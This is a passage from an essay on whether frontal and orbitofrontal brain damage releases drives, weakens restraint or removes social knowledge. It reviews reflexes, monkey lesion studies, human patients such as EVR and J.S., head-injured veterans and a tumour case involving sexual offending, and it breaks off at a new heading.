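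The neurologist Henry Head described patients whose feelings also grew stronger. They had damage to the thalamic region on one side, and stimuli affected them much more strongly on one side of the body. A pinprick there was more distressing, warmth could be intensely pleasant, and the singing of hymns could be unbearable. Head rejected the idea that irritated tissue was producing the extra feeling, as it produces a convulsion, because the change lasted long after the disturbance from the injury had settled. He concluded that the cortex was no longer inhibiting the thalamus. If he was right, release can intensify what a person feels, though his patients only overreacted to stimuli and did not start to pursue anything.

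### Reflexes that return

The grasp reflex is an even simpler case. A young baby grips a finger that strokes its palm. The reflex normally disappears after about four months, but some adults with frontal damage get it back. *The Neurological Exam of a Comatose Patient* describes the test, in which the examiner strokes the patient's palm between the thumb and index finger. If the reflex has returned, the patient grips the examiner's hand and can't let go. Doctors call this a frontal release sign. Others include pursing the lips when someone taps them and sucking when someone strokes them.

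Babies born without most of the brain also have the grasp reflex, so it doesn't need the cerebral hemispheres. *The Grasp Reflex and Moro Reflex in Infants* cites a measurement from an adult whose grasp reflex had returned after a stroke. The patient's hand responded 40 milliseconds after an electrical stimulus at the wrist, too soon for the signal to have travelled to the cortex and back, so the circuit is in the spinal cord. It is active in infancy, and Wiest argues that the maturing frontal cortex then inhibits reflexes of this kind.

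Doctors can see the grasp reflex in babies, before any restraint has developed, and again in patients whose restraint has failed. These observations separately support the two points that the release account has to establish, and few claims about human conduct have evidence this good. But the reflex reveals little about motives. The hand closes on whatever strokes it, and a patient who can't let go is plainly not holding on because he wants the finger. A grasp reflex in one hand also suggests damage to the premotor cortex of the opposite frontal lobe, which prepares movements, rather than to the orbitofrontal cortex.

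Frontal damage only sometimes brings the reflex back, and a primitive response in a damaged brain isn't always one that the damage released. *Neonatal Oral Imitation in Patients with Severe Brain Damage* describes twelve patients, six of whom opened their mouths when the examiner did, as newborns do. They were between 4 and 39 years old. One was a six-year-old boy who had bleeding around the brain at two months. His brain may never have developed the control that normally ends this imitation, so the behaviour may simply have persisted since infancy.

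### Patients who use whatever is in front of them

In 1983 the French neurologist François Lhermitte described utilization behaviour, in which patients with frontal damage handle or use objects that someone puts in front of them, without being asked. *Sense of agency in health and disease* gives the example of a patient who puts on a pair of spectacles lying there, then puts a second pair on over the first.

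Many of these patients also imitate people in front of them. A whole setting can trigger behavior too, a pattern Lhermitte called environmental dependency syndrome. When Lhermitte told one patient that he was in an art gallery, the man began to stroll about and comment on the pictures on the walls.

These acts are much more elaborate than a grasp reflex. Babies do not know how to wear spectacles or behave in a gallery, so the patients must have learned these routines before the damage. The routines now run when they should not, and in that respect they are evidence for release. But the damage seems to have released a habit, a learned link between a cue and an act, rather than a drive, because no need or appetite explains putting on a second pair of spectacles.

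Habits and drives should produce different behaviour. A hungry man in an empty kitchen goes looking for food. If an object sets off the act, as Lhermitte's account implies, a patient with utilization behaviour should not go looking for one in an empty room. Satisfying a need should also weaken an act that serves a drive but have little effect on a habit, because the cue is still there. An onlooker who sees only one act may confuse the two. A patient who drinks from a stranger's glass looks greedy or insolent, but the sight of the glass may have set off the act.

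Patients' explanations don't settle whether a disinhibited act expressed an old desire. According to *Utilization Behavior*, a review of the condition, patients notice no mismatch between their actions and their intentions, and claim that they wanted to do what they did. Patients with anarchic hand syndrome, by contrast, experience a hand's movements as contrary to their intentions. A patient with utilization behaviour can therefore sincerely report a wish that he may have inferred from his own actions.

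Researchers still disagree about which damage causes utilization behaviour and why. One plausible explanation is the competition account of Munakata and colleagues, in which the action prompted by the nearest object is the strongest one left when the patient's own goals receive too little support. It also explains why words can redirect the behaviour, since an instruction is another cue.

### The orbitofrontal cortex as a general restraint

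None of this evidence shows that the orbitofrontal cortex restrains drives. That idea was based largely on studies of monkeys that kept choosing something after it no longer brought a reward. In the standard test, reversal learning, a monkey learns that one of two objects always hides food. The experimenter then moves the food to the other object, and the monkey has to change its choice.

*Reward prediction error in learning-related behaviors* describes the first experiment of this type on macaques. Normal monkeys switched their choice quickly and got faster with each reversal, while monkeys without an orbitofrontal cortex were much slower and hardly improved. A monkey may stick with the old object because it can't stop itself, or because it hasn't learned that the old object has lost its value and the other has gained some. It was natural to conclude that the lost tissue had inhibited the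 old choice, but either failure would make a monkey look equally stubborn.

Izquierdo, Suda and Murray tested value more directly in 2004. They compared six normal monkeys with four that had lost the orbitofrontal cortex on both sides. The monkeys learned which objects hid which foods. When the researchers changed the value of a food, the normal monkeys adjusted their choices much more than the operated monkeys did. The operated monkeys also did badly at reversal learning. The operation had apparently damaged two abilities, or one ability that both tests needed.

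The surgical method turned out to matter. In the older experiments, surgeons usually sucked the tissue out, which also cuts fibres passing through or near the area. Injecting an excitotoxin, a chemical that overexcites nerve cells until they die, leaves these fibres intact. Rudebeck, Saunders and colleagues (2013), in *Prefrontal mechanisms of behavioral flexibility, emotion regulation and value updating*, used excitotoxins on seven monkeys and destroyed 77 per cent of the orbitofrontal cortex on average. They compared these monkeys with twelve unoperated ones. On the learning tests, they also compared them with three monkeys from earlier suction experiments and the ten controls from those experiments.

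The monkeys first went through nine reversals in a row. Those with excitotoxic lesions changed their choices as quickly as normal monkeys, while those with suction lesions did far worse. A trial-by-trial analysis of how the monkeys used rewards and mistakes showed no milder deficit in the excitotoxic group either.

The researchers then measured fear. They put food at the back of a clear box that held a toy snake, a toy spider or a neutral object, and timed how long each monkey took to reach over the object. Macaques fear snakes even if they have never seen one, so normal monkeys hesitate. In earlier work, monkeys with suction lesions had reached for the food readily. The monkeys with excitotoxic lesions hesitated as long as the controls.

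To test whether the monkeys' choices changed when a food became less valuable to them, the researchers taught them 60 pairs of objects. One object in each pair hid food, and half of these objects hid one food and half hid another. Each monkey then ate its fill of one food and chose between an object that had hidden that food and one that had hidden the other. Normal monkeys mostly switched to the food they had not just eaten. Both lesion groups switched much less, although control tests suggested that they could still see the objects and tell the foods apart, and that their appetite and preferences were normal.

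In another experiment, Rudebeck and colleagues used suction to remove only a narrow strip at the rear of the orbitofrontal cortex in three monkeys. This lesion was enough to reproduce both classic deficits.

| Lesion | Changing choice after a reversal | Reaching past a toy snake | Switching away from a food after eating one's fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole area, by suction | Impaired | Little hesitation | Impaired |
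| Whole area, by excitotoxin | Normal | Normal hesitation | Impaired |
| Narrow strip at the rear, by suction | Impaired | Little hesitation | Not tested |

Rudebeck and colleagues point out that damage to a neighbouring region, the ventral prefrontal cortex, has the opposite effect, impairing reversal learning but sparing the updating of food value. This is their answer to the objection that the food-value test may simply be harder than the others and so detect slighter damage. The strip experiment is less secure than the rest because it used only three monkeys, one of which already had an excitotoxic lesion. But it confirmed a risky prediction about where a small cut would do the damage.

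The food-value result also shows that a disinhibited act can look greedy when it isn't. A monkey that has just filled up on a food has less appetite for it, so if it still picks the object that hides that food, it is failing to use what it currently wants to guide its choice. That is almost the opposite of being controlled by a drive. The snake test is ambiguous too. A monkey that grabs food from beside a snake may have lost a restraint on hunger, or it may no longer be afraid. Reaching times alone don't distinguish these possibilities, which correspond to lost restraint and lost concern in people.

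### Objections and newer results

Schoenbaum, Roesch and colleagues (2009), in *A new perspective on the role of the orbitofrontal cortex*, had already argued that the data contradicted the theory that the area inhibits responses. After the excitotoxin results, Stalnaker, Cooch and Schoenbaum (2015) developed the argument in *What the orbitofrontal cortex does not do*. If the area restrained responses in general, an animal without it should have trouble giving up an old choice in reversal learning. Contrary to that prediction, monkeys without most of the area reverse normally.

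They also cite an experiment by Chudasama and colleagues in which a monkey has to reach for the smaller of two amounts of food to receive the larger. Monkeys with orbitofrontal lesions could still learn to inhibit the strong natural tendency to reach for more food. This is in some ways a better test than reversal learning, because the animal has to hold back something close to an actual drive.

Other work supports the suspicion about passing fibres. In *Aspiration removal of orbitofrontal cortex disrupts cholinergic fibers of passage*, Eldridge, Mohanty and colleagues (2024) removed the orbitofrontal cortex by suction on one side of the brain in three macaques. They then measured an enzyme that marks fibres carrying the chemical messenger acetylcholine. The operated side had less of the enzyme in the front part of the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal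 lobe that the surgeons had not touched. Damage to the anterior cingulate cortex is known to cause mild trouble with reversals and unusual reactions to toy snakes, so the lost fibres are a good candidate for the cause of the older results, but this is unproven. Eldridge and colleagues did not test behaviour, because damage on one side rarely has lasting effects on it, and the enzyme is an imperfect marker.

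The Society for Neuroscience's *Anxiety-Associated Brain Regions Regulate Threat Responses in Monkeys* (2019) complicates the snake result. Elisabeth Murray, who had also worked on the 2013 study, and her colleagues damaged either the inner or the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex in eight monkeys. These monkeys took longer than twelve intact ones to reach past a rubber snake or spider, so the area does seem to affect responses to threat, contrary to what the 2013 result suggested. Their hesitation is the opposite of the reckless grab for food that made the area look like a brake on appetite, though one could call it a release of fear.

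The best evidence that the orbitofrontal cortex plays some role in stopping now comes from rats. In *Optogenetic Inhibition of the Orbitofrontal Cortex Disrupts Inhibitory Control during Stop-Change Performance* (2024), researchers made cells in this region sensitive to light and then used light to silence them. The rats became worse at a task in which they sometimes had to cancel one response and make another. Severed fibres can't easily explain this, because the researchers cut nothing. But the task also requires a new response, so stopping may not have been the rats' only difficulty.

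The result may also not hold in monkeys or people. Rudebeck and colleagues observe that orbitofrontal damage affects rodents differently from macaques, and even within rats the location of the damage matters. Panayi and Killcross (2018), in *Functional heterogeneity within the rodent lateral orbitofrontal cortex*, found that damage to either the front or the rear of the area's outer part disrupted the use of changed food values in one kind of learning, but only damage to the rear disrupted reversals.

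Rolls (2023), in *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*, still holds that orbitofrontal lesions can impair reversal learning. But he thinks the animal persists with its old choice because the absence of an expected reward affects it too little. This explanation does not require a separate inhibitory mechanism to fail. The main disagreement about reversals is therefore compatible with the view that this area helps an animal keep track of what its actions are worth.

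People with orbitofrontal damage may still have real trouble stopping themselves, because the injury has disconnected other regions. Tumours, strokes and iron bars cut fibres as well as killing cells, so most human injuries resemble the suction lesions more than the excitotoxic ones. Eldridge and colleagues note that the fibre pathways near this area are arranged similarly in macaques and people.

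## Patients with orbitofrontal damage

The modern debate about the human orbitofrontal cortex rests on a few closely studied patients and one large group of war veterans. Their injuries were rarely confined to that area. But people, unlike monkeys, can say what a rule requires, what somebody else is feeling and whether they are sorry, so researchers have been able to study which of these abilities patients lose when their behavior changes.

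### EVR, who knew the rules

EVR was a successful professional, happily married with two children, and *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* describes him as a leader in his community. He then developed a large tumour beneath his frontal lobes. Surgery to remove it left him without the orbitofrontal cortex and the lower inner surface of the frontal lobes on both sides. Blair and Cipolotti (2000) recount in *Impaired social response reversal* that he then divorced twice and entered business ventures that led to a predictable bankruptcy.

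When Eslinger and Damasio published EVR's case in 1985, the changes had lasted eight years. His intelligence scores were so high that people had thought he was faking. Patients with damage higher on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, or on their upper outer side, did not change in the same way.

EVR showed little behavior that the release account would explain. His bankruptcy did not satisfy an appetite, and neither did Gage's abandoned plans. Blair and Cipolotti point out that nobody documented any aggression or trouble with anger in EVR, and Greene and Haidt (2002) observe that patients like him are more likely to hurt themselves than other people.

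In 1991 Saver and Damasio tested whether EVR had lost his social knowledge. In one test he had to predict what would happen next in cartoons of social scenes, and in another he was interviewed about moral dilemmas. His social knowledge was intact on both. He also performed normally on a test of working out what other people might be thinking.

This result fits a loss of concern better than a loss of social knowledge, because EVR could still explain what each situation required. But the tests described each situation to him and asked for his opinion. In daily life he had to notice for himself when a situation called for caution, so he may have kept his knowledge but failed to use it at the right moment.

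One man is also weak evidence about patients in general. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* compared 20 people with damage in that region with 9 who had damage to the upper outer part of the prefrontal cortex and 23 healthy volunteers. Only the ventromedial group did badly at interpreting nonverbal expressions of emotion. A patient may know that one shouldn't upset a guest but fail to see that the guest is upset.

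### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio explained the gap between EVR's knowledge and his conduct with the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily). When an act turns out badly, the body reacts, for example with sweating or a pounding heart, and the brain links that reaction to the kind of situation that caused it. When the person later considers a similar act, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex helps bring back the bodily state, which works as an alarm and lets the person reject the option without weighing it at length. On this view, EVR could still list the consequences of a bad investment but was not alarmed by them, so the hypothesis offers a mechanism for lost concern.

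Damasio and colleagues used electrodes to measure how well patients' skin conducted electricity, which increases with sweat and can reveal a slight emotional reaction. Patients with ventromedial damage showed no such reaction when they merely looked at pictures of social disasters, mutilation and nudity, but they reacted appropriately when the researchers asked them to describe the pictures. Their bodies could still produce the emotional reaction, but only when prompted. A reminder at the right moment might therefore restore some of the concern, which makes lost concern harder to distinguish from lost social knowledge than it first seemed.

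The best-known evidence comes from a card game devised by Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, in which players draw from four packs. Two packs pay well but carry even larger penalties, so they lose money in the long run. The other two pay less but have smaller penalties and make money overall. Healthy players learned to avoid the losing packs, and their skin conductance rose before they drew from one. Patients with ventromedial damage kept drawing from the losing packs and showed no such rise beforehand.

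The main objection is that the missing skin reaction may be a result of poor learning and not its cause. A player who hasn't learned that a pack loses money has no reason to be alarmed by it. The losing packs also pay more per card, so players have good reason to like them at first and must then change their minds. Berlin and Rolls (2004) suggest that some of the changes in orbitofrontal patients come from this kind of difficulty in reversing a choice that no longer brings a reward.

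An earlier experiment by Rolls and colleagues supports them. Patients who did worst on a reversal test with pictures on a screen tended to be those whose carers described them as most disinhibited. Severed fibres could explain this result, as they could in the monkeys. The correlation also does not show that poor reversal causes disinhibition. At least one patient behaved far worse than EVR but had no trouble with the cards.

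### J.S. and other people's anger

In November 1996 J.S., an electrical engineer in his fifties, was found unconscious with an injury to the right front of his head. A scan showed damage to both frontal lobes, including the orbitofrontal cortex, and to the left temporal lobe, almost certainly including the amygdala. A relative said he had been quiet, rather withdrawn and never aggressive before the injury. In hospital he wounded a member of staff, threw furniture at people and kept pushing a woman around in her wheelchair while she screamed in terror. Even a change of routine could provoke him. He never expressed regret for hitting nurses, and justified his violence by saying, for example, that people had been too slow.

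Blair and Cipolotti tested J.S. over a week in July 1997. They compared him with C.L.A., who had a motor neuron disease and extensive changes in the right frontal lobe. C.L.A. failed many standard tests of frontal function and sometimes laughed or cried inappropriately, but his relatives thought his personality was unchanged. They also compared J.S. with ten healthy men and ten prisoners serving life sentences for murder or manslaughter, five of whom met the criteria for psychopathy.

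| Test | J.S. | C.L.A. | Comparison average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards drawn from the losing packs, out of 100 | 24 | 95 | 32 (non-psychopathic prisoners) |
| Stories about other people's thoughts, out of 24 | 24 | 24 | 22 (non-psychopathic prisoners) |
| Stories in which someone feels angry, out of 10 | 0 | 10 | 7.2 (healthy men) |
| Stories in which someone feels embarrassed, out of 20 | 0 | 9 | 13.5 (healthy men) |
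| Inappropriate acts noticed in stories, out of 11 | 1 | 11 | 9.9 (healthy men) |
| Seriousness given to breaches of mere convention, out of 90 | 84 | 26 | 30 (non-psychopathic prisoners) |

The two patients' results on the card game were the opposite of what the somatic marker hypothesis predicts. J.S. mostly avoided the losing packs, while C.L.A., who behaved well, drew from them almost exclusively. Damasio's supporters could still point to J.S.'s skin responses, which were normal after a loud clap but very weak when he saw angry faces or pictures of weapons. He may have lost the bodily response to some kinds of danger but kept it for losses at cards.

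J.S. could tell when a character in a story would be happy or sad. In the stories about anger and embarrassment, he said the character would feel nothing, or "confusion". He had similar trouble recognising inappropriate acts. When a stranger in one story checked a baby's nappy, J.S. did not realise that anything was wrong, though most people expect the mother to be annoyed or distressed.

Yet J.S. knew the formal rules. He condemned both hitting someone and talking in class, and thought the second nearly as serious as the first. He still considered talking in class wrong when told that no rule forbade it, whereas C.L.A. and the non-psychopathic prisoners were much more relaxed about it. J.S. seems to have known which acts people prohibit without understanding why they object to them.

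Blair and Cipolotti propose that a system involving the orbitofrontal cortex normally responds to another person's anger by stopping the current behaviour and switching to another. With experience, a situation that has made people angry before can trigger the same response before anyone gets angry. Most people leave the stranger's baby alone because they foresee the mother's reaction. J.S. did not foresee anger or reliably recognise it, so it did little to restrain him.

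Blair and Cipolotti reject the simpler idea that J.S. had lost a general ability to inhibit himself. He did fail one test of inhibition. When asked to finish a sentence about a captain and his sinking ship with an unrelated word, he could not suppress "ship". But he passed the Stroop test, which requires people to name the ink colour of a word while ignoring the colour the word spells, and C.L.A. failed both tests without behaving badly. Blair and Cipolotti also object that saying J.S. had lost a special brake on aggression merely redescribes his symptoms. It would not have led anyone to expect his difficulty with embarrassment.

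The story tests can't prove that this difficulty caused the assaults. They do show a problem that failed inhibition can't explain, because J.S. only had to judge behaviour, not inhibit it. This points to lost social knowledge, although of a kind that an interview about moral dilemmas might miss.

The proposal also covers only some of J.S.'s conduct, since the woman in the wheelchair was terrified, not angry. He recognised fear in only one of nine stories, and his damaged amygdala may explain that better than his orbitofrontal injury. He was also poor at naming objects, another sign that the temporal damage may have mattered.

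In *The roles of orbital frontal cortex in the modulation of antisocial behavior*, Blair (2004) traces the aggression itself to a circuit that humans share with other mammals, running from the amygdala through the hypothalamus to the midbrain. This circuit produces reactive aggression, which is triggered by threat or frustration and has no further goal. Instrumental aggression is used to get something, such as money in a robbery. J.S.'s attacks usually followed an interruption to his routine, and Blair and Cipolotti never found them to be instrumental.

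Blair thinks the orbitofrontal cortex can raise or lower this circuit's activity depending on social cues, rather than simply inhibiting it. In his account, an attack becomes less likely when a higher-ranking individual is angry, and more likely when a lower-ranking one is angry or an expected reward doesn't arrive. As evidence, he cites electrically stimulated monkeys that attacked submissive animals and avoided dominant ones. This shows that rank affects rage, but not that the orbitofrontal cortex is responsible.

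If Blair is right, people with orbitofrontal damage should be less able to adjust their aggression to the people around them, and the damage could even make them less aggressive in some situations. The circuit behind this aggression existed before the injury, as the release account requires. However, like most sham rage, it needs a provocation, so it does not amount to a standing drive.

### Veterans with head wounds

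Patients like J.S. come to researchers' attention because they behave badly, which makes misconduct look like the usual result of the lesion. The Vietnam Head Injury Study largely avoids this problem because it selected soldiers by their wounds. *Frontal lobe injuries, violence, and aggression* (Grafman, Schwab and colleagues, 1996) compared 279 veterans with penetrating head wounds to 57 uninjured veterans of similar age and education.

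A relative or friend of each man, usually his wife, filled in a questionnaire more than ten years after his war service. Fifteen of its items concerned aggression, from irritability to fights. The Any Violence scale counted the items that applied to him at least sometimes, and the Extreme Violence scale counted only those that almost always applied.

Twenty men had damage only to the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and 14 only to the orbitofrontal cortex. Both groups scored higher on the Any Violence scale than the uninjured men and than men wounded elsewhere in the brain. The total amount of brain tissue lost was not significantly related to the scores, so the location of the damage seems to have mattered more than its size. On the Extreme Violence scale, both groups scored higher than the uninjured men but not higher than men wounded elsewhere.

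Grafman and colleagues don't report how aggressive each lesion group had been before the injury. That matters less here than in most studies, because a man's temper doesn't affect which part of his brain a shell fragment hits. Their measure of aggression is a greater weakness, since only 32 per cent of the men who told the neurologist that they had been violent had a relative who mentioned it when answering an open question about changes in behaviour.

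Most of the aggression was verbal. Relatives described up to 60 per cent of patients as showing milder signs, such as getting annoyed easily. Among men whose damage was limited to the frontal lobes, relatives reported fights for at most 14 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent of the uninjured. The damage raised the risk of violence, but most of these men did not get into fights, as far as their families reported.

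If everyone had a strong urge to attack and only this tissue held it back, many more of these men should have become violent. A supporter of the release account could reply that the urge varies from person to person, or that other tissue also restrains it. A later study of the veterans gives some support to the idea of individual differences. According to Kessler Foundation's *Study Finds Link Between Brain Injury and Aggression* (2011), aggression depended on both the site of the injury and the activity of a gene, MAO-A.

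Even a severe frontal wound can leave behavior unchanged. *E.L., a modern-day Phineas Gage* describes a man whose injury closely resembled Gage's but who showed no disinhibition and no decline in his work or social life. Researchers tested him over eight years. The damage was only on one side, so the intact side may have compensated, as Harlow supposed had happened with Gage.

If the stronger-urge explanation is right, veterans with orbitofrontal damage should have felt angrier than uninjured men. Families noticed more aggression in the men with purely orbitofrontal damage, but these men did not report significantly more anger than the uninjured men. Men with damage only to the anterior temporal lobe did report more anger, yet their families noticed no extra aggression. However, Grafman and colleagues found that the orbitofrontal group tended to be less aware of their aggression, and with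 only 14 men in that group, a modest increase in anger would be easy to miss.

The case of PG, which Brazzelli, Colombo and colleagues describe in *Spared and impaired cognitive abilities after bilateral frontal damage*, is better evidence of a stronger urge. A herpes infection of the brain destroyed large parts of her prefrontal cortex on both sides and some of her temporal lobes. She alternated between impulsiveness and apathy, and the only activities she started by herself served an "enhanced urge to eat and play games". A loss of inhibition would not explain why she did so little else. But temporal damage can change eating by itself, so PG's appetite may have little to do with her frontal lobes.

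Grafman and colleagues favour a version of the view that these patients have lost social knowledge. They suggest that the frontal lobes store plans and social rules which, when they come to mind, hold back cruder reactions. The veterans study did not test what the men knew, and both EVR and J.S. could still state rules. People injured before they had learned any rules offer a better test of what the region contributes to moral knowledge.

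### Damage in infancy

In *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage*, Anderson, Bechara and colleagues (1999) studied two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before the age of 16 months. One, subject B, was three months old when surgeons removed a tumour from his right frontal lobe. He recovered well and reached the usual developmental milestones. In his first years at school he had mild difficulty with self-control and with other children. By nine he lacked motivation and had limited contact with others.

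Both patients had normal basic mental abilities but severely impaired social behaviour. Like patients injured as adults, they ignored the future consequences of their decisions, and their bodies responded abnormally to the prospect of punishment. Anderson and colleagues found that, unlike those patients, they also reasoned poorly about social and moral questions. University of Washington's *The Prefrontal Cortex and Moral Behavior* puts their reasoning at the level of ten-year-old children. The two also treated other people worse than patients injured as adults did. Greene and Haidt contrast their lying and stealing with the troubles of patients like EVR, which were mainly self-inflicted.

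The age difference helps to separate three possible roles for the damaged region. It could store moral knowledge, be needed for a child to learn it, or keep a person from acting against it.

| If the region only | Injury in adulthood should | Injury in infancy should |
|---|---|---|
| stores moral knowledge | erase the knowledge | leave the person without it |
| teaches moral knowledge | leave knowledge and conduct intact | leave the person without the knowledge |
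| enforces restraint | spoil conduct but spare knowledge | spoil conduct but allow normal learning |

EVR kept his moral knowledge, so the orbitofrontal region can't be its only store. The infant cases suggest that the region does more than enforce restraint, since a child who lacked only restraint could still learn which acts are wrong. Helping people learn can't be its only role either, because EVR's conduct collapsed long after he had learned the rules. The evidence fits best if the region helps children learn the rules and helps adults use them.

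The same signal could both teach people how to behave and later restrain them. A child who feels bad when his mother is angry learns what angers her, and an adult who foresees anger refrains from the act that would provoke it. Someone who loses the signal in adulthood would keep the lessons without their emotional force, while someone who loses it in infancy would never learn them properly. The signal could be either Damasio's bodily alarm or Blair and Cipolotti's response to anger.

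Blair disagrees about how children learn not to harm others. He argues that they learn by connecting harmful acts with the victim's distress, and that this requires the amygdala but not the orbitofrontal cortex. The lack of knowledge in the patients injured in infancy could also be a result of their conduct, because a child who gets on badly with other children has fewer chances to learn from them. Two patients are too few to rule this out.

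Later work is consistent with the original two cases. Taber-Thomas and colleagues found that people with early ventromedial damage more often approved of self-serving acts that broke moral rules or harmed others, according to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical*. One patient said it would be fine to lie on a résumé or to harm an annoying boss. The review *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* cites two other research groups that found earlier damage does less harm to general thinking but more to social and moral reasoning.

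Moral judgement is also somewhat abnormal after adult injury. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six people with ventromedial damage on both sides. They were unusually willing to approve of harming one person to save several others, which differs from approving of harm for one's own benefit. Someone who approves of harm to save others may still understand that harm is bad but feel less horror at causing it.

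A man injured at nine seems to have still known how he should behave and cared about it. *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* reports that he was a well-mannered boy and an excellent student until an iron bar fractured his skull, after which he became disobedient and quarrelsome. At 40 he told doctors that he had punched his adolescent son for little reason and had suicidal thoughts afterwards. He had also attacked friends, and he avoided asking for forgiveness because he feared that a reproach might make him attack again. His case fits a loss of restraint better than anything reported about EVR or J.S. But he and his mother supplied the history decades after the accident, and surgery at 18 had made him worse.

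*Early bilateral and massive compromise of the frontal lobes* describes an apparent exception, an eight-year-old called GC with almost no intact frontal tissue on either side. GC had trouble with planning and abstraction but kept many of the normal social and emotional abilities. If GC continues to develop normally, the frontal lobes can't be essential for learning how to treat people. But subject B's difficulties were also mild in his early school years, so GC may have been too young for serious trouble to appear.

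Subject B's history also doesn't fit the usual account of release. A three-month-old baby has not yet learned to hold anything back, so the operation can't have removed a working social restraint and at most kept one from developing.

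## Offending that began with a brain lesion

Wounds and strokes leave permanent damage, so researchers can compare the patient only with how he was before the damage. A tumour sometimes allows a better comparison, because surgeons can remove it and researchers can see whether the behaviour stops. In 2003 the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow published a case in which the behaviour stopped twice, each time after surgeons removed a tumour.

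### A tumour that grew back

The patient was a 40-year-old schoolteacher in Virginia. According to CBS News' *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior*, in 2000 he began collecting pornography, much of it showing children and adolescents. He then made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter and was convicted of child molestation. He failed a treatment programme because he kept asking for sexual favours. The day before his sentencing, he went to hospital with a headache and suicidal thoughts, and propositioned the nurses there. The Hook's *Pedophile fix* adds that he had trouble walking and repeatedly wet himself. A scan showed an egg-sized tumour pressing on the right orbitofrontal cortex.

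The sexual misconduct stopped after surgeons removed the tumour. He completed a treatment programme and eventually went home to his family. About a year later, part of the tumour grew back and he started collecting pornography again. A second operation stopped that too.

In most lesion cases the behaviour changes only once, at about the time of the damage, and something else in the person's life may have changed then too. The schoolteacher's behaviour came and went twice, each time with the tumour, so an unrelated cause would have had to come and go at the same times.

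The evidence is much weaker without a reversal, as in the case of Charles Whitman, who killed 16 people in Texas in 1966. He left a note asking for an autopsy to find a physical cause for his violent urges, which found a small tumour compressing his amygdala. But most of the experts involved stressed that nobody could establish a connection, according to *Forensic neuropathology* (2026). The police had shot Whitman dead, so nobody could remove the tumour and see whether the urges went away.

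The schoolteacher's recovery may also have had other causes. After the first operation he was in treatment and had strong reasons to behave. *Idiopathic and acquired pedophilia as two distinct disorders* (Scarpazza, Finos and colleagues, 2021) lists medroxyprogesterone among his medicines, a hormone drug that lowers testosterone and can reduce sexual desire. If he took it after surgery, it may have helped. But the threat of prison had not stopped him before the operation, and neither treatment nor good intentions explain why the behaviour returned when the tumour did.

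How the tumour had its effect is less clear. Surgeons can't revive dead tissue, so some of the tissue that mattered was probably still alive under the pressure. The pressure may have stopped it from working by restricting its blood supply. But tumours can also irritate surrounding tissue and cause seizures, much like the abnormal discharges that Jackson traced convulsions to. Removing the tumour would end either effect.

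### Weaker restraint or stronger desire

Swerdlow said that the man knew his conduct was wrong, thought nothing was wrong with him, and did not stop. Scarpazza and colleagues also report that his moral reasoning was intact. Lost social knowledge is therefore an unlikely explanation for his behaviour, at least if it means not knowing the rule. That explanation better fits a case from 1862 that they describe, in which a 78-year-old man assaulted a child and could not recognise that this was morally or legally wrong. Doctors eventually diagnosed him with dementia.

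The schoolteacher told his doctors that "the pleasure principle overrode" everything else. He might have said this whether his restraint had weakened or his desire had grown.

His history doesn't show whether he had these urges before the tumour. The case report states that he had no abnormal sexual problems or urges for most of his life, but according to CBS News this was his own recollection. A man convicted of molesting a child has an obvious reason to deny an old attraction to children. The statement also covers only "abnormal" urges, so we can't tell from it how strong his ordinary sexual interests had been. Burns thought that the tumour might have released existing urges, but added that "we just don't know".

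Propositioning nurses the day before his sentencing hearing looks like lost restraint, but other details favour a stronger urge. The press accounts describe only sexual misconduct, with no thefts, fights or reckless spending, which a general loss of restraint might also have produced. He also built up a collection of magazines, which took repeated effort and suggests that he was seeking sexual material more than before. However, reporters and police may have paid less attention to the rest of his behaviour.

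In the invented example used earlier, a person acts only if his urge minus his concern and restraint is above zero. With an urge of 4, concern of 3 and restraint of 2, the total is −1, so he does nothing. If a tumour either raised the urge to 5 or lowered restraint to 1, the total would be 0 and he still wouldn't act. If it did both, the total would be +1 and he would act. Removing the tumour would reverse both changes at once, so even a perfect reversal couldn't show how much each contributed. To find that out, doctors would have had to measure the patient's sexual interests, and his self-control in unrelated matters, before and after each operation.

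*Pedophilia and Temporal Lobe Disturbances* describes two professional men who became sexually interested in children late in life. One had frontotemporal dementia and the other had scarring of the hippocampus, a part of the temporal lobe important for memory. Both had recently become more sexually active in general, and brain scans showed low activity in the right temporal lobe. The report suggests that such damage can increase sexual interest, which may then unmask a predisposition to paedophilia. On this account, a weak attraction could become strong enough to act on without any loss of inhibition. But the evidence that either man had such a predisposition is no better than in the schoolteacher's case.

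Scarpazza and colleagues collected 19 cases in which sexual interest in children, or offending against them, first appeared with a neurological disorder. The damage was in many places, including the frontal and temporal lobes, the hypothalamus, the basal ganglia and the brainstem. Most of the patients had other changes in personality or self-control, and at least six were hypersexual. One patient had surgery on the basal ganglia but was also taking pramipexole, a drug for Parkinson's disease that can itself cause compulsive sexual behaviour and may have contributed more to his behaviour than the lesion did.

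A man who is both hypersexual and disinhibited may approach a child without having developed a lasting preference for children. The schoolteacher fits this description only partly. He pursued adult women, including his landlady, whom he talked about raping, but he also sought out images of children. Patrick Kelly, a neurosurgeon at New York University, told the Associated Press that he had never seen a tumour turn someone into a paedophile, although he had seen tumours make people hyperactive, forgetful or apathetic.

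The case also raises the philosophical problem of distinguishing being unable to stop from simply not stopping. Burns called the man "totally unable to control his impulses", while Swerdlow said only that he didn't stop. People usually excuse what someone can't help more readily than what he fails to resist. The man went on asking for sexual favours while awaiting sentence, which suggests that he was unable to stop. He might have done the same if the prospect of prison no longer mattered to him, though his distress the day before sentencing is some evidence against that.

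Showing that the tumour caused the conduct does not settle whether he was to blame for it. Every act depends on a brain, so a cause in the brain can't be enough to excuse someone. The neurologist Michael Fox, who has studied such cases, says in SciTechDaily that his results don't show whether these patients are responsible or should be punished like anyone else, but do highlight the importance of those questions.

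### Looking for a shared network

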